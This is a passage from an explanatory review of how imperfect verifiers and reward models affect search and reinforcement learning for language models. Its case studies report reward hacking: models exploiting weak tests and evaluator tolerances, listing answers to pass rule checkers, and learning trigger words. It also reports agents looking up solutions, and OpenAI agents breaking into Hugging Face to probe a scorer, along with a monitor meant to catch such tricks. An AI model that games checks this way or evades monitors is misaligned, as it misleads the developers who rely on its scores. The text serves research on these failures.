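At a given KL, reinforcement learning improved the gold score less than best-of-n did, and also damaged it less. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising KL during reinforcement learning, a common safeguard. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score.

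They compared two sizes of policy, the model that writes the answers. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation. It peaked at about the same distance as the smaller one, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. So the stronger reasoner produced better answers but was about as prone to over-optimisation. They compared only two sizes, and these models wrote single answers. The models could not inspect the checker or run code to probe it, as a coding agent in 2026 often can.

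Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

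It also found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests that a stronger model is less likely to rely on the crudest shortcut, though removing that shortcut leaves others.

### Giving the checker more weight

A system can also use the checker's score while it samples, so that high-scoring answers become more likely without always winning. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, study sampling in which the probability of an answer is proportional to

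P(answer) × V(answer)^α

Here P is the reasoner's probability of writing the answer, V is the checker's estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, and α is the weight given to the checker (unrelated to the α in the earlier formulas). At α = 0 the system ignores the checker. At α = 1, if V is accurate, it samples from the reasoner's correct answers in the same proportions as the reasoner would write them. Larger values concentrate the sampling on answers the checker scores highly.

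The weight multiplies the checker's errors along with its information. Suppose the reasoner is equally likely to write either of two answers, one correct and one wrong. In the first case below, the checker scores the correct answer twice as high as the wrong one. In the second, it scores the wrong answer 10 percent higher than the correct one.

| Weight α | Chance of the correct answer when the checker is right | Chance of the wrong answer when the checker is slightly wrong |
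|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 52% |
| 5 | 97% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 72% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 87% |

Fadeeva and colleagues prove that if the logarithm of every score is within δ of its proper value, the errors shift at most αδ/2 of the total probability from some answers to others. For scores within about 10 percent of their proper values, that is at most 5 percent of the probability at α = 1 and 50 percent at α = 10. The loss of accuracy may be much smaller, since some of the probability may move between equally good answers.

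In their experiments, a small mathematics model wrote the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter checker trained to judge mathematical steps scored them. Their method samples each step using two scores, which estimate whether the step is correct and whether the unfinished answer is likely to end correctly. It then takes a majority vote over five finished answers. Across five benchmarks, its average accuracy was 59.5 percent with a weight of α = 1, 63.1 percent with α = 10 and 62.5 percent with α = 20. In a separate test on samples of 100 questions, the best weight was usually between 3 and 5. The best weight appears to depend on how good the checker is on the task, which a developer can learn only from answers whose correctness is known.

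Beam search relies on the checker more heavily. At each step, it keeps the few partial answers with the highest scores and drops the rest. With scores for step correctness alone, it raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark, which resembles the checker's training problems, from 70.6 percent for a single unchecked answer to 77.4 percent. On science questions, it lowered accuracy from 56.0 to 44.8 percent. Across all five benchmarks, it averaged 46.0 percent, against 47.9 percent for a single unchecked answer, and generated more than thirty times as much text.

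Larger beams eventually lowered accuracy outside the checker's own subject. In tests on 100 questions per benchmark, accuracy began to fall when the search kept about three partial answers on science questions and about five on olympiad problems.

One of the failures was on a problem about prime numbers in a sequence, which required an argument about divisibility. The beam search instead wrote out the terms of the sequence one by one, up to the twenty-first. Every step was true, and the checker correctly scored each one close to 1, the maximum. But the scores measured only correctness, and none of the steps brought a solution closer.

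Sampling can also fail when the checker is badly matched to the task. In one example, the question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page running from "parrot" to "property". It would, because "pink" falls between those words alphabetically. A plain majority vote among the reasoner's answers got this right. But the checker gave higher scores to answers that tried to connect the words by meaning, so the guided method got it wrong.

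### Search methods that limit the damage

Beam search and best-of-n go wrong partly because they always take the highest score, and other search methods do better with the same checker. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the checker's quality by its mean squared error ε² on answers drawn from the reasoner. If the checker overrates an answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts, the mistake has little effect on this average, but with enough attempts best-of-n will find that answer and choose it. The paper proves that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a certain threshold.

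Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, limits how far the chosen answers can move from what the reasoner would ordinarily write. It accepts or rejects samples at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Beyond a set point, extra samples neither raise the checker's score nor lower true quality. In one experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and levelled off.

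No search method can remove the checker's errors altogether. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases in which it falls short of the comparison system by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

They call C coverage, although it differs from the coverage defined earlier. C measures how much more likely good answers are under the comparison system than under the reasoner. If every answer is either right or wrong and the comparison system gives only the reasoner's correct answers, C is 1/p.

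A stronger reasoner therefore lowers the bound. With ε² at 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.25 for a reasoner that is right once in 100 attempts and 0.10 for one that is right once in 16. This comparison assumes ε² is the same for both reasoners. But stronger reasoners often make errors that are harder to catch (see the previous section), which could raise ε² and cancel part of the gain.

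A better reasoner can also shorten the search. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025), the expected number of attempts until the first acceptance is 1/s, where s is the probability that the checker accepts a candidate. The leap-year loop takes about 1.9 attempts on average. The small model Qwen3-1.7B took about six on average with an accurate checker and about eight with an approximate one, because the approximate checker accepted fewer answers.

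Mukherjee and colleagues also study searches that limit how far the accepted answers may depart from the reasoner's usual output. Loosening the limit eventually stops helping, and the remaining shortfall is then

(1 − p) × (1 − p(τ − f)/s)

This is the gap between the precision ceiling and 100 percent, derived another way. In the experiments, larger Qwen models had a smaller shortfall, mainly because their p was higher. The formula treats τ and f as constants, so it applies to a search that draws answers blindly and keeps those that pass, but not to a reasoner that adapts to the checker.

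### Backtracking

When a checker scores an answer step by step, small errors can build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is correct. The aim is to sample correct strings evenly. The checker estimates how promising each unfinished string is, and its only error is overrating those that end in a.

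If the checker overrates a's by 10 percent, a system that builds the string letter by letter picks the letter a 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. Over 100 letters the difference is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters the average number of a's is 5,238 instead of 5,000, while chance variation is only about 50, so the system's strings are all still correct but almost never typical. The compounding error changes which correct strings the system produces, and this matters if the system is supposed to stay close to the reasoner's natural range of answers.

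Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the system delete steps as well as add them. At each move it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses between two kinds of move:

- It adds a step, with a weight equal to the reasoner's probability of writing that step times the checker's score for the longer answer.
- It deletes the last step, with a weight equal to the checker's score for the current answer.

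If the checker overrates an unfinished answer, the system is more likely to enter it but also more likely to back out of it. These effects cancel in the long run, so how often each finished answer appears depends only on the reasoner's probabilities and the final score.

The cancellation works even when the errors are large. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the method gets as close as desired to the right distribution if every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the right value and the final check is exact. The number of moves needed for a finished answer grows roughly with the cube of its length, and a small change to the method reduces this to the square. When whole answers are generated and then filtered, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with length.

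Backtracking also helps when the checker's scores lag one step behind, so that a bad step shows up only after the next one, as in a second example by Rohatgi and colleagues. A system that only moves forward gets no guidance from these scores because they come too late to affect its choice, but a system that can go back can use them.

The main guarantee holds only if the final check is exact. If that check is faulty too, the method cannot reach the right distribution, though the errors still don't grow with length in the same way. The guarantee fits well with a proof search that has a rough guide to promising steps and a sound proof checker at the end, but not with a reward model that scores both the steps and the finished answer.

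The experiments so far are small. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking reproduced the proper spread of test lengths better than forward-only sampling, but it was no better at reproducing the mix of data types. The benefits mostly required extra computation, although backtracking found correct answers faster on one synthetic task designed to delay the checker's feedback.

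### Exploited tests and evaluators

Outside such controlled settings, it is hard to tell how many accepted answers come from exploiting the checker. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates exploitation from real success by using programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. In the leap-year task, this could mean changing the expected answer for 2023 to "yes" while leaving the instructions unchanged. No program can then follow the instructions and pass, so every pass means the model followed the tests instead. The pass rate therefore directly measures how often a model exploits the tests when honest work cannot pass. A model may do this less often when an honest solution is available.

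Some ordinary benchmarks contain tasks like this by accident. In July 2026 an OpenAI audit estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software engineering work, were broken. When a broken task's tests reject correct solutions, better programming doesn't help an honest model pass, but a model that works out what the tests expect still can. If all the broken tasks were of this kind, an honest model could score no more than about 70 percent, and a higher score would be a warning sign.

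In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, counting exploits as successes raised the estimated time horizon from about 11.3 hours to over 270. The gap is probably so large because a loophole in the scoring may take no longer to exploit on a long task than on a short one. Counting exploits therefore adds the most successes on the longest tasks, where honest success is rarest, and a high estimate depends on those tasks. If METR missed any exploits, even 11.3 hours would be too high.

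A reasoner can search outside its assigned task for what the checker accepts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Systems exploit faulty checkers even in mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs, an evaluator scores the results and the best programs become the starting point for new ones. They reported that it exploited faults in several evaluators. In one geometry problem, the evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a small tolerance, and AlphaEvolve placed points so close together that the differences fell below it. The usual repair was to replace approximate arithmetic with exact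 arithmetic or with cautious bounds on the error. The mathematicians could make such repairs because they examined the high-scoring constructions and recognised that these did not solve the intended problem.

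## Training a reasoner on a faulty checker's verdicts

Search uses the checker's verdicts only to choose among answers, whereas training uses them to change the reasoner, so a mistaken verdict can affect every answer the model writes afterwards. But training combines many thousands of verdicts, so random mistakes largely cancel out. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether the checker's errors form a pattern the model can learn.

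### One training update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) commonly uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one GRPO update into four steps. In the leap-year task, with invented numbers, they could go like this:

1. The model writes eight programs for the same prompt. Three are correct, one checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and four are wrong in other ways.
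2. The tests give a reward of 1 to each program that passes and 0 to each that fails. The three correct programs and the divisible-by-4 program pass.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward (0.5) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (also 0.5). The result, called the advantage, is +1 for the four programs that passed and −1 for the others.
4. The software adjusts the model so that programs with positive advantages become more likely and programs with negative advantages less likely.

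The false verdict enters at step 2. It gives the divisible-by-4 program an advantage of +1, when correct verdicts would have given it −0.77. It also changes the other programs' advantages, because all of them are calculated from the same average and standard deviation. The correct programs get +1 instead of +1.29, so the update favours them less strongly.

If all eight programs get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

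### The J threshold

A correct answer earns a reward with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Their average rewards therefore differ by

J = τ − f

which statisticians call Youden's index. Subtracting the group average leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. Here σ = √(s(1 − s)), where s is the probability that the checker accepts a candidate.

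Rad and colleagues use this to predict how p, the chance of a correct answer, changes during training. In the simplest version of their model, one adjustable number sets the balance between correct and wrong answers, and training proceeds smoothly with learning rate η:

rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) enters twice, because groups in which nearly all answers are alike offer little to compare, and because adjusting the model changes p less when p is already close to 0 or 1. Everything else on the right is positive, so p rises towards 1 if J is positive, falls towards 0 if J is negative, and drifts at random if J is zero.

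The leap-year tests have a τ of 0.95 and an f of 0.25, so J is 0.70. According to the equation, a model starting at p = 0.40 takes about 1.4 times as long to reach 90 percent accuracy as it would with a perfect checker, and about five times as long to reach 99.9 percent. The random timeouts cause the late slowdown. With a perfect checker, rewards hardly vary once almost every answer is correct, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the few remaining errors. Timeouts prevent this magnification by keeping the rewards varied.

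The checker from an earlier example accepts 20 percent of correct answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, so its J is −0.60. A model that starts out right 90 percent of the time and is trained on its verdicts will get worse until it is almost always wrong. The decline is slower at first because there are few wrong answers to reinforce.

The threshold τ = f also determines whether checking makes accepted answers more accurate. Above it, however, training and selection have different limits. Selecting programs with the leap-year tests could never give more than 71.7 percent accuracy, but in this model, accuracy from training on the same tests approaches 100 percent. Training does better because it pools many verdicts about similar programs instead of relying on one verdict about one program, so even a small average difference in reward eventually leads the reasoner to write correct programs.

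Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training runs are limited in length, so slower learning can also mean a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean verdicts. So even when the errors are random, J doesn't fully determine how much they lower the final score.

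The equation also implies that the reasoner must start with some chance of answering correctly. If p is zero, it stays zero however good the checker is, because the model never writes a correct answer for training to reinforce.

### Experiments with random errors

The title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, sums up the optimistic view. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and scored it on 90 others, always with uncorrupted tests. The model's average score was 0.487 out of 1 before training and about 0.890 after training with clean verdicts.

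In the main experiment, every test result for a whole group of programs was sometimes reversed at once. The table compares average scores late in training with the result from training without these reversals.

| Share of groups reversed | J | Difference from clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20% | 0.9–0.6 | Within 1 point |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.4 points lower |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.0 points lower |
| 40% or more | 0.2 or less | Substantially lower |

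The experiment can't rule out larger losses. At 20 percent, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 30 percent of groups, 30 percent of the updates push the wrong way and cancel another 30 percent. The remaining 40 percent of the original signal is enough to learn from, given time.

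Flipping verdicts on individual programs did more harm than flipping them for whole groups. At a 10 percent rate, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.863 with individual flips, compared with 0.883 with group flips and 0.884 with clean training. A second model, GLM4 9B, lost more from individual flips, although most of these comparisons rest on only one or two training runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and 0.900 with real tests. The two judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

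Some reasoners also tolerate more checker error than others. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02 percent on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.85 percent after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30 percent of questions, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the equation predicts only slower learning.

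### Errors that repeat

The derivation of J assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Plesner and colleagues' artificial noise is similar because they drew new flips each time a problem came up, so no particular mistake kept earning rewards. They note that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

The leap-year tests break this assumption. Their f of 0.25 is an average over the divisible-by-4 programs, which pass, and the other wrong programs, which fail. Training removes the programs that fail, but it doesn't favor the century rule over plain divisibility by 4, because both earn the same reward. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of answer do equally well, the kind that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. A stronger starting model therefore makes up for the gap in these tests. The reasoner would probably learn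 to always apply the century rule if it usually remembered it before training, and to never apply it if it usually forgot.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much such gaps matter in real test suites, and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained two groups of copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. One group received rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then scored both groups on new tasks with the larger suites, which should favour the group trained with larger suites because the same kind of test decided both its rewards and its final scores.

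The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the final scores differed by 0.20 points. The upper confidence limit on the difference was 0.75 points, well below the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. Of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, Zhang judged about 48 percent to be wrong. The rest failed because of problems with the tests.

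Training did not make these errors more common. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they appeared at their long-run rate from the first steps of training. Two other small models showed the same pattern, except that the errors became rarer in one of them. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so the result does not show what a larger model would do with more training.

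*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west") without finding any rule.

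To detect answers that list train names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and ran the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They then trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles diverged partway through training, and the gap kept growing. With a checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero.

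Some of the shortcuts looked like real rules. For instance, GPT-5 wrote a rule that a train goes east if it has any car from a list of particular cars, which again identifies the individual examples.

| Study | Error in the checker | Can one habit earn rewards on many tasks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random reversals, redrawn each time | No | Small losses up to 30% of groups reversed |
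| Zhang | Particular wrong programs pass on particular tasks | Not in any pattern Zhang found | Inflated reward, no measurable loss of accuracy |
| Helff and colleagues | Lists of answers pass as rules | Yes | Growing gap between reward and real success |

Gupta and Joshi explain the difference similarly in their survey. They say the overall error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. The experiments in the table can't establish this by themselves, because they also differ in model size, task and length of training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested it in a more controlled way by building different errors into the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" drove accuracy down to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker. When the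 trigger for wrongly accepting an answer was that it opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model did not learn to exploit it.

A collapse like this is hard to predict from the initial value of J. If 1 percent of wrong answers contain "python" at first, f is 0.01 and J is close to 1. As the model learns to write the word, f rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0.

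### Does a stronger model exploit the checker more?

A better reasoner has less to gain from exploiting the checker on tasks it can already do. A model that attempts the problems honestly is rewarded about as often as it can solve them, while one that uses a trigger that reliably fools the checker is rewarded every time. Switching to the trigger therefore raises the average reward by 0.40 for a model that solves 60 percent of the problems, but by only 0.05 for one that solves 95 percent.

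This protection disappears on harder tasks. Across all the models they tested, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels of their benchmark and 458 on the ten harder levels. Giving GPT-5-mini more computing for reasoning increased its shortcuts from none at the low setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Older models such as GPT-4o used none, but they differ from GPT-5 in many ways besides their training, so the two-checker experiment is better evidence that the reward was responsible.

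A weak model may also fail to exploit a checker because it never produces the output that would trigger the checker's flaw, so what a model has seen before can matter as much as its general ability. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. In later reinforcement learning, two models, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

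Once exploitation starts, it can reinforce itself. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training with a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They identify two forces that change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so their influence grows as they become more common. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors, if these have features in common with the correct answers. The second force can also hold accepted errors back.

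Reward can therefore rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50 to 80 percent during training, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 50 percent. Correct accepted answers then fall from 45 to 40 percent of all answers, but a developer watching the reward sees a 30-point improvement.

Systematic false rejections have a different effect, because they withhold rewards from good work. Models can learn to avoid these rejections. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

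### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often the checker errs, they can adjust the training update to account for its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a backward correction, which changes the reward, and a forward correction, which changes the weight of each answer in the update.

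The backward correction replaces a verdict V, which is 1 or 0, with

(V − f)/(τ − f)

In the leap-year example, the corrected reward is about 1.07 for an accepted program and about −0.36 for a rejected one. Since correct programs pass 95 percent of the time and wrong ones pass 25 percent of the time, their rewards average exactly 1 and 0, respectively. The corrected rewards are therefore right on average, even though any single verdict may still be wrong.

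This requires accurate values for both τ and f, and becomes unstable when the two are close. With τ at 0.6 and f at 0.5, every accepted answer counts as +5 and every rejected one as −5, so chance dominates the update unless the groups are very large.

The forward correction needs only τ. It gives accepted answers a weight of 1 − τ and rejected answers a weight of −τ, which are 0.05 and −0.95 in the leap-year example. The weights average zero for correct programs and −0.70, or −J, for wrong ones. The update therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to one. The value of f affects the size of the update but not its direction.

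To estimate τ during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. If the main checker accepted 90 answers and the rechecks suggest that 10 of the rejected ones were also correct, the estimate is 90/100, or 0.90. This method assumes that every accepted answer is correct, which is reasonable for a strict mathematics checker but not for a weak test suite. It also relies on the small model's verdicts being right.

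Both corrections have to come after step 3 of the update. A corrected 0-or-1 reward still has only two possible values, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would give the same advantages as the uncorrected reward.

Correcting the reward for the checker's errors raises scores a lot in some artificial settings and less with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker's false rejections depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward.

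Neither correction can correct for a blind spot, because both apply the same adjustment to every accepted answer. The divisible-by-4 program gets the same 1.07 as a correct one. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates when the answer key contained wrong answers that the model itself tended to give.

### Improvement from random rewards

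A reward assigned by coin toss has a J of zero, so on average a model should learn nothing from it. In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that models sometimes appeared to learn from random rewards anyway. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gains disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems.

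Later researchers suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60 percent of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.80 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If this explanation is right, random rewards made the model better at recalling answers it had memorised.

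Shao and colleagues had offered another explanation based on clipping, a rule usually included in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model. They argued that clipping reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, and that Qwen tends to solve mathematics problems by writing code, which works well. Another group replied that this effect is too small to provide a learning signal and reported gains in some models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

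On any of these accounts, the improvement came from something already in the model. The dispute also affects how much other results can be trusted, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. A developer who sees scores rise on an old benchmark cannot conclude that the checker supplied useful information.

### What no agent can learn from corrupted rewards

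All of these results depend on some knowledge of how the checker fails. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked what an agent can learn without such knowledge. In their model, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward that may differ from it. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

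They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an ideal agent that knows the truth. They prove that if every pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a situation's true reward is 1 − r instead of r. The corruption also differs, so that the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower's high reward is false, but from its observations alone, the false reward could equally be the one for baking cakes.

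Better reasoning does not solve this. Everitt and colleagues also studied agents that use probability theory to infer the true rewards from the observed ones. Such an agent can still fail almost completely, even when at most two situations have corrupted rewards and most situations are fairly good. If any of 100 situations could be corrupted, the agent may settle permanently in one worth 0.01 when another is worth 1. This can happen because, whichever situation the agent prefers after seeing every observed reward, there is a possible world with the same observations in which that situation is the worst.

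Extra information can remove the obstacle. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees a situation's reward only while it is in that situation, so the faulty sensor in the shower is the only source on the value of showering. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each situation from elsewhere, in one of two ways:

- It can observe the situation's reward from at least one place known to be free of corruption.
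- It can observe the reward from more than 2q places, when at most q of them are corrupt.

In the second case, a majority vote is enough. If at most one source is corrupt, at least two of any three sources will be correct and will agree. The condition limits how many sources can be corrupt, so three test suites written from the same mistaken requirements would not meet it.

Moya and colleagues prove a similar result for RLVR. The prompts, programs, verdicts and updates would be the same whether every program that passes the tests is correct or the divisible-by-4 programs are wrong. No monitoring system that uses only these records can tell the two cases apart, and no adjustment based only on them can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. This limit also applies to penalties that keep the model close to its starting point.

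The theorem doesn't cover knowledge from other sources, such as what a language model has read about the calendar. But an ordinary RLVR update doesn't use that knowledge, because it rewards a program that passes even if the model could have said it was wrong.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether each is correct, then using the results to adjust training. They prove that this can both reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers, provided the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward for errors. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only part of the answers was enough.

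Offsetting a strongly exploitable error may take a lot of outside information. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Gupta and Joshi report that using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Updating the checker as the model improves

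Coding agents tend to score higher on tasks with weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests accepted a known-wrong solution with tasks whose tests did not. Across 134 submissions, models scored about 14 points higher on the tasks with weak tests, even when human-rated difficulty was the same. This doesn't show that the models cheated, since weak tests also pass unintentional errors.

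The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward can stay effective as a coding model improves. It reasons that every test suite or judge captures only part of what the user wants, and a more capable model finds more ways to score well without doing the rest. The team concludes that developers should keep rebuilding the checker during training.

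The team put this into practice with Qwen-Turbo after removing some obvious loopholes, such as later versions of the code that revealed the answer. Tampering with tests was no longer associated with higher pass rates. But the agent looked up existing solutions in 4 percent of attempts, and it passed 72 percent of those, compared with 60 percent of all attempts.

The team then added a monitor that examines everything the agent does, including its commands and network access, and penalises suspicious behaviour. After each stage of training, another AI agent reviews a sample of attempts for new tricks and adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

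| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

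The drop from 28.57 to 0.56 percent probably overstates the improvement, because the same monitor penalised the behaviour and measured it. If a model learned a trick missing from the list, the monitor would not flag it. The rise in unflagged passes has the same weakness. An independent review of the accepted solutions would show how much of the change is real.

The claim that no fixed reward can last is also broader than the evidence supports. A sound proof checker keeps rejecting invalid proofs without updates, and Zhang found that small models did not increasingly exploit fixed, leaky tests. The argument is strongest for tasks like software engineering, where nobody can write down everything that counts as a good solution. Even there, the updates help only if the reviewer has information the old checker lacked. Unlike the tests, the Qwen Team's reviewer could examine how the agent had reached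 its answer, but it was itself an AI model, so someone would have to check its judgement.

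## When a strong model outgrows the errors of a weak teacher

A model trained on a faulty checker's verdicts can become more accurate than the checker. This is easiest to explain when the checker's errors are random and cancel out, but it can also happen when the checker is a weaker model whose mistakes are not random. Researchers call this second case weak-to-strong generalisation, and it is the best evidence that a stronger reasoner can make up for an unreliable checker.

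The set-up is simpler than reinforcement learning. A weak teacher model labels a set of examples, and a stronger student model trains to reproduce the labels. The teacher acts as the checker, since its labels are the student's only feedback on which answers are right.

### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model as a stand-in for the people and a large one as a stand-in for the more capable model. Both had already learned from a large body of text (pretraining). For a typical task, the experiment went like this:

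1. They split the training examples in two and trained the small model on one half, using the true labels.
2. The small model labelled the other half, making some mistakes.
3. They trained the large model on those labels and measured its accuracy against the truth.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy, the ceiling, shows roughly how well the large model can do the task.

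They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the errors in the labels did no harm. The measure is relative, so a student at 89 percent, with a teacher at 88 and a ceiling model at 90, also has a PGR of 0.5. In the first example, the student still makes 2.5 times as many errors as the ceiling model.

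### Results for language, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, with yes-or-no answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
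| Chess puzzles, predicting the best move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to about 0.4 or more when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching in several small steps |
| Reward modelling, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

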